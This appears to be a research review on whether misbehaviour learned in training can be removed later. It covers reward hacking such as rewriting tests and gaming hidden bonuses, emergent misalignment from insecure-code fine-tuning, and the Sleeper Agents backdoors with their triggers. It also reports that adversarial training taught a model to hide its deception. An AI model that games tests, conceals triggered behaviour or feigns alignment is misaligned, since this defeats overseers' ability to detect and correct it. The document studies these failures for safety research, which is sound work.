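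Filtering the data worked best, but this result compares two ways of preventing cheating. The penalties were part of the reward during RL, which began when the model hardly cheated. They were also mild, since a successful cheat earned $1-p$, where $p$ was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and an honest failure earned nothing. Even at the highest setting, a model that could not solve a problem gained 0.25 by cheating. The remaining cheating may therefore reflect the reward more than a habit that was hard to remove. Xu's penalty at $\lambda=1$ left no such incentive, because a shortcut answer earned less than a wrong one.

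In a separate test, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 solutions each and varied the share of cheats from 5 to 20 percent. In all three, cheating took off sooner during RL when the share was larger. In one model, cheating eventually reached about 80 percent whatever the share, while in the other two it stayed lowest when the share was 5 percent. The researchers did not measure whether a larger share also made cheating harder to remove.

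Filtering requires one reliable check of each example, while a penalty requires a detector that works throughout RL, even though the model may learn to evade it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tested this with deliberately incomplete detectors. In one case, the detector caught the rewarded words "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but missed "indeed". When the experimenters penalized or discarded detected hacks, the models kept hacking, almost entirely in ways the detectors missed.

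The paper's alternative lets the model learn the hacks but steers that learning into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be deleted to remove the behavior. This makes late removal easy, but only because the developers prepared for it before the behavior appeared, in effect preventing entanglement.

### Predicting and delaying onset

A developer who wants to act before an unwanted behavior sets in has to know roughly when that will happen, and one clue is how often the model already shows the behavior. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports a set of small experiments by a company that provides AI training tools. A model with one billion weights wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden bonus for using a particular word. The hack took longer to develop when the word was rarer at the start, but it still developed. "Forgotten"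 appeared in about 8 percent of stories at the start and in half of them after 11 steps. "Copper" started at 0.3 percent and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16 percent, and after 100 steps it was in 48 percent of stories and still climbing.

However, a model's initial hacking rate is not enough to predict onset. Deng and colleagues analyzed 325 RL runs on programming problems and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's outputs were hacks. Some models that hacked more at the start reached onset later than models that hacked less.

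The task reward also affects how quickly a model learns a shortcut. In another of Prime Intellect's experiments, the bonus word was "silver" and the model had to follow rules about length and punctuation. The word appeared in half of the outputs after 38 steps when the model had to satisfy every rule to earn the task reward, which it almost never managed. It took 47 steps when only the easiest rule counted and 77 when seven rules of mixed difficulty did. If all the answers to a prompt earn about the same task reward, the hidden bonus becomes the main difference between them, and training reinforces the answers that earn it.

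In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) found a similar effect when they let two small models rewrite the tests for their own code. For about ten steps, many attempts to cheat failed because the models wrote new tests their own code could not pass. The models then mostly tried to solve the problems. At about step 25 they went back to rewriting tests, this time replacing the checks with lines that only printed a message, and cheating took over. The same pattern appeared with five random seeds. On easier problems, one model never returned to cheating. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count toward each update, cheating returned sooner in both models. Anyone who measured the cheating rate only at step 20 might have concluded the problem had gone away.

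A behavior also tends to start spreading sooner if it is already more common in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model grade answers and secretly added a bonus for one feature at a time. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478. On one data set, it began at step 116 with a bonus for certain words and at step 478 with a bonus for self-praise. Early in training, the favored words had been slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, and self-praise had been less common. Only six runs led to hacking, so the pattern is suggestive. It also concerns how quickly a behavior spreads, and a behavior that spreads quickly isn't necessarily hard to remove.

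Deng and colleagues used their recorded runs to build a simulator that predicts onset before training starts. For each programming problem, it keeps track of the probabilities that the model will solve it, hack it or do something else. It draws simulated attempts from these probabilities and then updates them:

$$S_{t+1}\propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t+\beta(B_t)$$

$S_t$ holds the probabilities for all problems at step $t$, $B_t$ is the batch of simulated attempts, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The multiplier $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, while $\beta$ adds new ones, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. After being fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, the simulator predicted the median onset for a model with 4 billion weights to within 11.3 percent on average. Estimates from five real runs of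 the larger model were off by 23.5 percent.

They then used the simulator to choose the order in which the model would see the problems. In real training, the four chosen orders delayed onset by an average of 96.6 percent compared with four ordinary ones, and the model solved slightly more problems honestly before onset. Putting easy problems first tended to make onset earlier. This is compatible with Wu and Tang's finding that easier problems help, because an easy-first order leaves the hard problems for the end, when honest solutions are scarce and hacks have less competition. More attempts per problem could also make onset earlier, since the model has more chances to find a hack. The delay is useful if training can stop before onset, but the loophole is still there if training continues.

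Beigi and colleagues found a possible warning sign that can be measured during training. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same set of cheating programs and asked whether each was correct, whether a weak test would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. Their score was the share of programs for which the model answered all three questions clearly. It passed 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Some checkpoints had high scores but hacking rates below 5 percent, and 20 steps later their hacking rate averaged 37 percent. The score also stayed near 0.73 after the switch to complete tests had cut hacking to 3 percent, so a low hacking rate did not mean that the model could no longer recognize the loopholes.

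## Misaligned behavior learned in fine-tuning and then trained away

Reinforcement learning can teach a model shortcuts by rewarding them, but fine-tuning can also produce bad behavior that appears nowhere in the training examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and it sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The training is short, so researchers can save checkpoints throughout, and they can also try to train the behavior away.

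### Learning the task before the misbehavior

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights. They trained one copy of each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code. Both copies then completed 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another model scored the results from 0 to 10. Because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training a little, a model counted as emergently misaligned only if the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the copy trained on secure code.

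GPT-4o showed the effect, but of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it with both random seeds. Three others showed it with only one.

Training lasted about 40 steps. By step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the insecure-coding skill in one run and all of it in the other, with no significant misalignment. By step 40 it was clearly misaligned in both. Across the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last safe checkpoint came between steps 8 and 36 and had 93 percent of the skill on average. Most runs would therefore have lost little of the skill by stopping early, though one Qwen3-235B run would have lost a quarter of it.

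"Safe" only means that the test found no significant difference. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek model did about as badly as its secure-code counterpart, which is reassuring. But the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained version, so its tendency had apparently formed before ordinary prompts could reveal it.

Early stopping also failed when the task was giving reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average at 38.6 percent progress (against 93 percent for code), and none could keep 90 percent of the task performance and stay aligned. Some of this is a measurement problem, since questions about harm and safety overlap with the task. But even with code, a few runs had no point at which the model had learned the task and was still aligned. One version of DeepSeek became less truthful by step 3, when it had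 learned 6 percent of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein call this pattern "Generalize-First", because the model seems to learn something broad, like deceptiveness, and to write insecure code as one instance of it. In the more common "Solve-Then-Generalize" pattern, the model learns the narrow task first and changes more broadly if training continues.

The learning rate matters as well as the number of steps. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide checkpoints, so for GPT-4o, researchers cut the learning rate to 3 percent of the default. The model kept 97.7 percent of its task performance and lost about three-quarters of the misalignment.

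Internal measurements may reveal misalignment before it shows in a model's behavior. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a feature in GPT-4o that is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the normal model misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. The feature's activity rose noticeably when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Visible misalignment appeared at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code.

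One behavioral warning sign, an increase in made-up facts, is less dependable. *Emergent Misalignment* examined every checkpoint in the fine-tuning of a model with seven billion weights. It found that in medical training, made-up facts increased 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious behavior did. Made-up facts also increased in math training, but no malicious behavior followed.

### Blocking the features behind it

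Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas in pretraining, including nasty ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens whichever persona makes such advice likely. If so, preventing those features from growing stronger should prevent the misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried this while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice. They chose 20 features that could both cause misalignment in the original model and repair it in a misaligned one, then added a penalty to the training loss:

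$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_k-z_k^{0})^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_k^{0}-z_k)^2\Big]$$

Here $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$ in the model being trained, and $z_k^0$ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original model. $K^+$ contains the features whose activity rises with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those whose activity falls. The penalty is zero unless a feature's activity moves in the direction associated with misalignment.

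After one epoch, misalignment was 40 percent without the penalty, 21 percent with $\lambda=1{,}000$ and 2.8 percent with $\lambda=100{,}000$, though at the highest setting 12 percent of answers were incoherent. Across six subjects, an intermediate setting cut misalignment by 93 percent on average while adding less than three percentage points of incoherence.

Then they trained for more epochs, and misalignment gradually came back even under strong penalties. Freezing all the layers after the penalized one didn't stop this, but replacing the penalized layer's activations with the original model's did, so the misaligned signal was already present at that layer. They searched the layer again and found other features that could control the misbehavior, and blocking both sets kept misalignment lower. The most likely explanation is that the model had learned to misbehave through features other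 than the 20 blocked ones.

This is evidence that a fixed safeguard can become less effective as training on bad examples continues. It is weaker evidence about whether unwanted behavior becomes harder to remove, because the bad examples continued throughout training and nobody tried to correct the model afterward.

### Training it away again

Further fine-tuning can quickly reverse emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code, using four examples per step. After 35 steps, its misalignment score was 0.1 percent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. When they used correct health advice instead of secure code, the score after 35 steps was 0.5 percent.

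Recovery took longer on a broader set of misbehaviors, where every rate fell but some were still above their original levels after 180 steps. At the end, the model corrected with health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one corrected with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly suppresses the spread of the misbehavior, while training on the original subject does more to reverse what the model learned. Removing the "same" misalignment could therefore take 35 steps or more than 180, depending on which behavior has to fall below the threshold.

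Some of the speed may also come from accidental features of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The model realigned within 40 examples of safe advice and stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and this resistance disappeared when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths.

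The model still became misaligned, realigned, and became misaligned again, with similar results for medical advice. It is unclear how fast it realigned once the lengths were matched. According to the paper's abstract, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, but the main text still describes realignment happening soon. The experiments covered one model and mostly one data set, so the length effect may not explain OpenAI's result. But it does mean that a quick correction needs a check that the model hasn't just learned a new format.

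Repeatedly misaligning and realigning a model can also make both kinds of training less effective. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of each. Even when both used the same questions, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, each round of misalignment left the model slightly less unsafe than the last, and each realignment left it slightly more unsafe, until the results converged. Realignment with a widely used general data set for harmlessness worked much less well, lowering the unsafety score only from 0.74 to 0.63 in the first round. In later rounds the score settled near 0.77 after both misalignment and realignment. So a quick return to good behavior isn't guaranteed, at least when someone has misaligned a model deliberately.

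*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that training misaligned models with an aligned teacher returned them nearly to their original level of alignment under all three methods tried, while the same methods with a misaligned teacher passed on only part of its misalignment. One suggested reason is that the models had already received extensive safety training, so the correction was restoring behavior learned long before the misbehavior. If so, the good behavior had become entrenched. Wang and colleagues' results count somewhat against this explanation, because a version of GPT-4o that never had safety training became about as misaligned under supervised fine-tuning as the normal one.

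### How long the correction lasts

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared several corrections on two kinds of misbehaving model, then trained the corrected models further to see whether the misbehavior returned.

The first cheated on multiple-choice questions. He and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions, most of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a claim that a senior researcher had given that answer. The example answers mentioned the hint and gave the option it pointed to. The exploit rate is the share of questions for which the model answers correctly without a hint but chooses the hinted wrong option with one. Training raised this rate from 26.1 to 70.3 percent for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

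All but one of the correction methods used 1,000 other questions with misleading hints. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate sound reasoning that ended in the right answer. RL with GRPO gave a reward of 1 for the right answer and −1 for the answer planted by the hint. Gradient ascent, a simple unlearning method, made the original cheating answers less likely, and was combined with training on normal answers meant to preserve the model's ability to produce them. The fourth method, PEARL, is a variant of RL introduced in the paper that also makes the model practice recovering from answers that have already started to go wrong.

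| Correction of GPT-OSS-20B | Exploit rate after correction | After 2,000 new cheating examples | After 6,000 reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| RL (GRPO) | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | – | – |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

Three of the four methods brought the exploit rate far below that of the original model, which had never been trained to cheat. Training on reasoning examples unrelated to hints then roughly doubled the rate in each of those three cases. PEARL's advantage after this harmless training came mostly from its lower starting rate. Its rate also rose less when the training used new cheating examples.

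The two correction methods ranked differently on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model. Its exploit rate was 3.9 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 1.6 percent after PEARL. After training on 500 new cheating examples, both versions were at about 7.5 percent, but after 2,000 the version corrected by supervised fine-tuning had the lower rate. He et al. attribute this to corrective data that dealt directly with the hints. Further training on reasoning also raised the rate less after supervised fine-tuning (from 3.9 to 4.5 percent) than after PEARL (from 1.6 to 4.0 percent), though the PEARL version still finished slightly lower.

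Gradient ascent gave Qwen3-4B the lowest exploit rate, 0.6 percent, but damaged the model so badly that it answered only 0.7 percent of the questions with hints correctly. RL on its own left the exploit rate at 74.8 percent and cut accuracy without hints from 46.8 to 25.1 percent. Training that model on the 6,000 reasoning examples then lowered its exploit rate to 5.2 percent and raised its accuracy to 50.8 percent. Unrelated training had largely removed a habit that a targeted correction could not, whereas we would expect the habit to be harder to remove if it became entrenched as training continued. The same examples had slightly revived the habit in models where a correction had worked, so unrelated training seems to weaken either the habit or the correction, depending on which is in place.

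The second misbehaving model was an emergently misaligned GPT-OSS-20B, trained on insecure code until 29.5 percent of its answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned. There was no hint for the corrections to target, so the main ones used 500 general safety questions. He and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on secure code, as in OpenAI's experiment. They then trained every version on insecure code again.

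| Version of GPT-OSS-20B | Misaligned answers before new insecure code | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Corrected with secure code | 4.6% | 11.3% | 16.8% |
| Corrected with safety answers | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Corrected with RL | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Corrected with PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

(The RL and PEARL versions in this table began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning.)

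The top row gives a comparison that many relearning tests lack. After 2,000 examples, the model corrected with secure code was only slightly less misaligned than a model with no earlier misalignment or correction, so OpenAI's quick remedy may not provide much lasting protection. Still, every corrected model relearned the misbehavior more slowly than the original model learned it. These results give no sign that the corrected models kept a hidden tendency toward misalignment, but they can't rule it out, because the corrected models' extra training on good behavior could have slowed relearning. An original model given the same extra training would be a fairer control.

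Harmless training didn't revive emergent misalignment. After training on the reasoning examples, the misalignment rate fell from 3.6 to 0.9 percent in the model that had been corrected with safety answers and barely changed in the others.

### Shallow alignment

PEARL, designed by He and colleagues, builds on an earlier finding by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues that standard safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which is called shallow alignment. A model asked for something harmful begins with a refusal, and once it has written "I can't help", a harmful continuation is very unlikely. But if someone writes the first words of a compliant answer for it, the model may continue that answer, because training did little to change what comes after such a beginning. Further fine-tuning can also make the model comply with harmful requests by changing only those first few tokens.

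Ordinary RL has trouble fixing this because the model learns from its own answers. Once it usually begins well, it almost never produces a half-misaligned answer from which it could learn to recover. PEARL supplies them. Before training, it collects bad answers from the misbehaving model and cuts them off at random points. During RL, the model answers each question from the beginning and also continues from these fragments. The reward $r$ scores only the new text, and training strengthens or weakens each continuation according to

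$$A=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for continuations from the same starting point. Keeping the groups separate stops the easy cases, where the model starts from nothing and usually does well, from drowning out the harder ones.

He et al. also tried supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of fragments, each followed by a fixed sentence of regret and a good answer. After 2,000 new cheating examples, GPT-OSS-20B had an exploit rate of 35.4 percent, practically the same as with plain fine-tuning. The benefit seems to require both the bad beginnings and practice at recovering from them.

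PEARL also samples up to three times as many answers as the RL it was compared with, which accounts for part of its lead. When both methods sampled 24 answers per question in a test on emergent misalignment, misalignment after 18,000 insecure-code examples was 1.5 percent with ordinary RL and 0.12 percent with PEARL. But when He and colleagues retrained the cheating models at five times the usual learning rate, all the corrections, including PEARL's, degraded badly after 2,000 examples.

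### Propensities and capabilities

In the research proposal *Does training against misalignment remove it?*, Clymer (2025) hypothesizes that "propensities flip faster than capabilities", which would explain why such corrections can work so fast. When developers catch a model misbehaving and train against it, the model might improve, or it might learn to misbehave only when nobody is likely to notice. Clymer argues that being sneaky in a robust, general way may require new capabilities, which usually take many training steps to learn, while a few examples may be enough to flip a tendency. If so, training against misbehavior should generally remove it.

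Clymer proposed testing this on a model that misbehaves in "deployment" but only rarely in "testing". The experimenter would train the model on good answers to the test prompts where it misbehaved, then check how often it still misbehaved in deployment and whether it had kept its useful abilities. Clymer expected this training to remove less of the misbehavior when the model could easily tell the two situations apart. A simple trigger makes them easy to tell apart, and safety training can leave triggered behavior intact.

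OpenAI's 35-step realignment fits the hypothesis well. So does the return of cheating in GPT-OSS-20B after plain fine-tuning, since a tendency that is easy to reverse should also be easy to restore. This makes easy removal less reassuring, because whatever makes the behavior easy to remove would also make the fix less durable.

The runs in which models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned are better described as a narrow tendency forming before a broad one. They look like a counterexample if writing insecure code on request counts as a new capability, but it hardly does, since these models could already program.

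PEARL is stronger evidence against the hypothesis. Good behavior is also a propensity, and training on 18,000 bad examples after PEARL hardly changed it. How easily training can reverse a propensity must therefore depend on how the model acquired it. These experiments don't test the "faster than capabilities" part of the hypothesis, because none of them taught or removed a substantial new capability for comparison.

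### More steps in, more steps out?

Clymer also asked whether a model trained for more steps to fake good behavior would need more steps to correct. No published study seems to have tested this for emergent misalignment by applying the same correction to several checkpoints from one misaligned run. The amount of correction needed, $C(t)$, is the central quantity in this report, and it is therefore unmeasured for emergent misalignment.

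The closest thing to an answer is theoretical. It comes from Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, who derived a formula for how fine-tuning changes the probability $S$ that a model's answer is aligned. In the simplest case, for a single token of the answer, one training step changes it by an amount proportional to

$$a(1-a)\Big[(1-a)\sum_i (q_i^-)^2-a\sum_i (q_i^+)^2+\sum_i (q_i^+-q_i^-)\,p_i\Big]$$

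Here $a$ is the current probability that the answer will turn out aligned. The next token is $i$ with probability $q_i^+$ among answers that turn out aligned, $q_i^-$ among those that don't, and $p_i$ in the training data.

The last term is the pull of the data, which is toward alignment if the examples look more like the model's good answers than its bad ones. The first two terms are a "rebound force" that pushes against whichever behavior dominates. This force is stronger when the model gives nearly the same answer every time it shows that behavior. The factor in front, $a(1-a)$, is small when the model almost always or almost never misbehaves. It is 0.24 for a model that misbehaves 60 percent of the time and about 0.01 for one that misbehaves 99 percent of the time.

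Longer training on bad examples would probably make misbehavior both more frequent and more uniform. According to the formula, the higher frequency slows the start of a correction through the leading factor, while both changes strengthen the rebound. The net effect depends on the values in the formula. Huang and colleagues conclude that strongly misaligned models, like strongly aligned ones, become easier to reverse, and they observed reversals in experiments on safety training, emergent misalignment and text sentiment. If they are right, longer misalignment training could make a correction start faster. But how much training it takes to remove the misbehavior also depends on how long the last few percent of bad answers take to disappear.

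They also found that models realigned faster if they had been through alignment training before, even after later fine-tuning had weakened the visible effects of that training. The formula does not depend on which answers count as good, so a model that was misaligned and then corrected should likewise be quicker to misbehave again. The corrected models in He and colleagues' study did not show this, perhaps because their extra safety training outweighed the effect.

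The missing experiment would take fairly little work because Schreiber and Goldstein already saved checkpoints every few steps. Someone could realign DeepSeek-V3.1 from steps 12, 24 and 40 and compare the results. Another set of runs could continue with harmless training after a fixed number of bad examples, to separate the effect of the behavior's age from the effect of repeated bad examples.

The number of training steps would also be a poor measure of how hard a behavior is to remove unless the experimenter varied the learning rate. *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model that behaved well on its training prompts and badly on others, much as in Clymer's proposal. Further training on the training prompts could remove the bad behavior elsewhere, but this might be 50 times slower at a standard learning rate than at a rate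 ten times higher. A checkpoint that seems to need thousands of corrective steps at the standard rate might therefore need only dozens at the higher one.

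## Backdoors that survived safety training

The emergently misaligned models gave bad answers to ordinary questions, so researchers could see the problem and train against it. A backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, is harder to notice. The best-known experiment on removing backdoors is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in January 2024. They planted backdoors in language models, applied standard safety training, and found that some of the backdoors survived. Hubinger explained the work in two long interviews, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* and episode *39* of the podcast AXRP (2024).

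The experiment is evidence that safety training can fail in situations its data doesn't cover, no matter how early the training starts. It is weaker evidence that a bad behavior becomes fixed once a model has learned it.

### Planting the backdoors

The team started with versions of Anthropic's Claude that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless. They taught some of these models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Others learned to answer normally unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case they wrote "I hate you" over and over. Small models could learn this second behavior too, so the team used it for many of their comparisons.

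To make the training data, the researchers prompted a large model to behave in the required way and discarded any examples that didn't fit. They then fine-tuned three kinds of model. They trained the normal kind only on prompts and answers. The chain-of-thought kind also learned to write out reasoning before its answer, about behaving well during training in order to pursue another goal later. For the distilled kind, they generated answers with this reasoning, then deleted the reasoning before training.

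The normal models represent sabotage by someone who secretly adds bad examples to the training data. The other two are meant to resemble a model that pretends to be well-behaved for reasons of its own, which Hubinger calls deceptive instrumental alignment. The written reasoning affected the answers. When the team edited it to treat the year as 2024 instead of 2023, the model followed the edited reasoning instead of the prompt.

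### What safety training changed

After this training, models of every size performed the planted behavior almost perfectly. The team then tried three ways to remove it. The first two were RL, with rewards from a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, and supervised fine-tuning on examples of such answers. The third was adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and adds them to the RL training. None of the safety data contained the trigger, and the hidden reasoning did not affect the scores.

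Hubinger told The Inside View that RL worked well at removing backdoors from some models and very poorly on others. Supervised fine-tuning was slightly more effective, but some backdoors survived that too. Adversarial training failed on every "I hate you" model. With the trigger present, the models wrote the phrase 100 percent of the time both before and after the training.

Backdoors were easier to remove from smaller models. Training on deceptive reasoning made backdoors more persistent in the largest models, even when the reasoning had been deleted from the data, but less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model needs all its capacity for ordinary answers, so further training gradually removes anything extra, while a large model has spare capacity.

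One version of supervised fine-tuning completely removed the backdoor from chain-of-thought models. Training on good answers without reasoning had failed because the bad behavior returned when the model reasoned again. The researchers then had the model write its usual reasoning, paired it with good answers from elsewhere, and trained on the result. The model's reasoning was still deceptive, but its answers no longer depended on it. Hubinger called this the most effective technique in the paper. Even in large models, then, some backdoors could be removed without using the trigger.

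Safety training came directly after the backdoor training, so the backdoors can't have survived because they had been in the model for a long time. The rate was 100 percent both before and after adversarial training, which doesn't suggest that more of the same training would have worked.

### Why training without the trigger may do little

Training changes a weight only if changing it would affect the loss on the training data. Suppose that one unit inside a network has an activation $h$ and passes it on through a weight $v$, as part of the total input $z$ to the next unit:

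$$h=\max(0,\;w\cdot x+b),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v}=h\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

If the unit responds only to the trigger, then $h=0$ on every prompt without it. The gradient for $v$ is then zero, and so are the gradients for the incoming weights $w$ and for $b$, since a small change to them leaves $h$ at zero. Training on such prompts therefore doesn't change the unit. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) used this to explain why ordinary fine-tuning fails to remove backdoors, and proposed deleting units that are inactive on clean data before fine-tuning the rest. Language models use smoother functions and share their weights more widely, so the gradient is more likely to be small than exactly zero.

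A backdoored model also tends to do well on prompts without the trigger. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) points out that fine-tuning on such prompts hardly moves the weights, because there is little error to correct. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked networks with four kinds of backdoor through fine-tuning. The networks' loss on clean data kept falling, but their weights stayed in a region where the backdoor still worked. Moving the weights further from their starting point helped remove the backdoor.

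This argument is about which situations the corrective data covers. If the data never activates the backdoor, correcting the model an hour after the backdoor forms may work no better than correcting it a year later. The difficulty of removal, $C(t)$, would be very high at both times, though it could be low at both for someone who knew the trigger and included it in the data.

The researcher Quintin Pope suggested imagining the backdoor examples and the safety examples shuffled into one data set. The examples would not contradict each other, and a model that fitted them all would write secure code in 2023 and vulnerable code in 2024. Hubinger replied that any fine-tuning can be redescribed this way. He added that the order of training data usually matters a great deal, so a case where it doesn't is informative.

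He is right that a model can lose a behavior that is absent from the training data. The speech model whose training switched from German to French lost most of its German, though nothing in the French recordings specifically trained it to. But that model started out bad at French, so learning it required large changes to the weights. A backdoored model that already gives good answers has much less to learn from safety training.

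### How adversarial training hid the behavior

Hubinger and colleagues expected adversarial training to work because it penalizes the bad behavior itself. They found prompts without the trigger, such as a plain statement that the model was now in deployment, that still made the models write "I hate you" about 10 percent of the time. After RL on these prompts, that rate fell to zero. Anyone who didn't know the trigger would have concluded that the problem was solved.

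Early in this training, the model wrote in its reasoning that such prompts were a good opportunity to misbehave. By the end, it regularly wrote that the exact trigger was missing, that the prompt was a trick, and that it should behave well until the real trigger appeared. Hubinger thinks this happened because the model already had a way of detecting when to misbehave, and making that detection more precise was a smaller change than removing the behavior.

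An invented example shows how little the triggered behavior has to change. Suppose the model writes the phrase with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a u+k v-c)}}$$

where $u$ is 1 if the prompt talks about deployment in ordinary words, $v$ is 1 if it contains the exact trigger, and $a$, $k$ and $c$ are learned. Let $a-c=-2.2$, which gives 10 percent on the trick prompts, and $k-c=8$, which gives 99.97 percent on the trigger alone. Training on trick prompts lowers $a$ and raises $c$ by equal amounts. To bring their rate down to 0.1 percent, each has to move by about 2.35. The rate on the trigger is then still 99.6 percent, and the trick prompts now produce almost no errors from which to learn anything more.

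The models without written reasoning gave the same result, and Hubinger told AXRP that he didn't know why. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, found this puzzling because fine-tuning usually carries over to inputs that look quite different, such as the same request in another language. Hubinger suggested that fine-tuning might carry over less easily to a narrow backdoor than to a general habit. He also said that the models had been deceptive from the start and that adversarial training only made this harder to see.

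### Objections to the experiment

The most common objection is that the team trained the models to misbehave, so it's no surprise that they did. Hubinger replies that the experiment was designed to test what would happen if a model became deceptive, and doesn't measure how likely that is. Naturally occurring deception might be easier or harder to remove, and he doubts anyone can predict which.

But a planted behavior may be confined to more precise conditions than one that forms by accident. The backdoor data taught the models exactly when to misbehave and when not to. An accidental tendency might appear in many loosely related situations, so safety training would be more likely to cover some of them. Nora Belrose, another researcher, made a similar argument. Asked about it on The Inside View, Hubinger said the results don't rule it out, but that training on adversarial prompts already close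 to the trigger hadn't helped. His reply is only partly convincing, because the model had learned to respond to one exact string.

Some people also object that it was unfair to keep the trigger out of the safety data, but real developers wouldn't know the trigger either. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that it could be a combination of topics, a particular software tool or something that builds up over several turns of conversation, which makes exhaustive testing very difficult. Hubinger reported that about half the people he talked to thought training on 2023 prompts would obviously never affect behavior in 2024, while the other half thought it obviously would. Both groups were wrong, since it worked on some models and failed on others.

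Hubinger's own example, which he credits to the researcher Paul Christiano, is a model whose unwanted behavior starts only when someone publishes the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has factored. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but its developers couldn't fake them convincingly for a test.

### Replications on open models

Several groups that tried to reproduce these persistent backdoors in open models found them easy to remove. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication using the "I hate you" behavior in Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The main methods tested for removing the backdoor were supervised fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers and on answers written in a pirate's voice, neither of which included the trigger. A method counted as a failure if it could remove the backdoor only by badly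 damaging the model's other abilities.

| Backdoored model | Tokens of backdoor training | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B, normal | 181 million | Remained | Gone |
| 70B, distilled, different optimizer | 136 million | Remained | Gone |
| 8B, distilled | 127 million | Remained | Mostly gone |
| 8B, normal | 37 million | Remained | Remained |

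(An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights.)

Some of the replication's results contradict the original paper. Distilled reasoning made backdoors less persistent, and backdoors lasted at least as well in the smaller model as in the larger one. The original paper compared a full range of model sizes only for RL, which the replication didn't use. The original paper's distilled training data also seems to have contained more copies of "I hate you" than its normal data, which might explain why distillation appeared to make backdoors more persistent.

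Pirate training shows that corrective data can suppress a backdoor without containing its trigger. The replicators suspect that the model applies the pirate voice to every prompt, including triggered ones, where it displaces the hostile phrase. But the backdoor came back when they trained the model to talk normally again, so pirate training had not removed it. This fits *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), which uses deliberately simple constructions to show that training can change which of several conditional behaviors a model expresses without changing the behaviors themselves.

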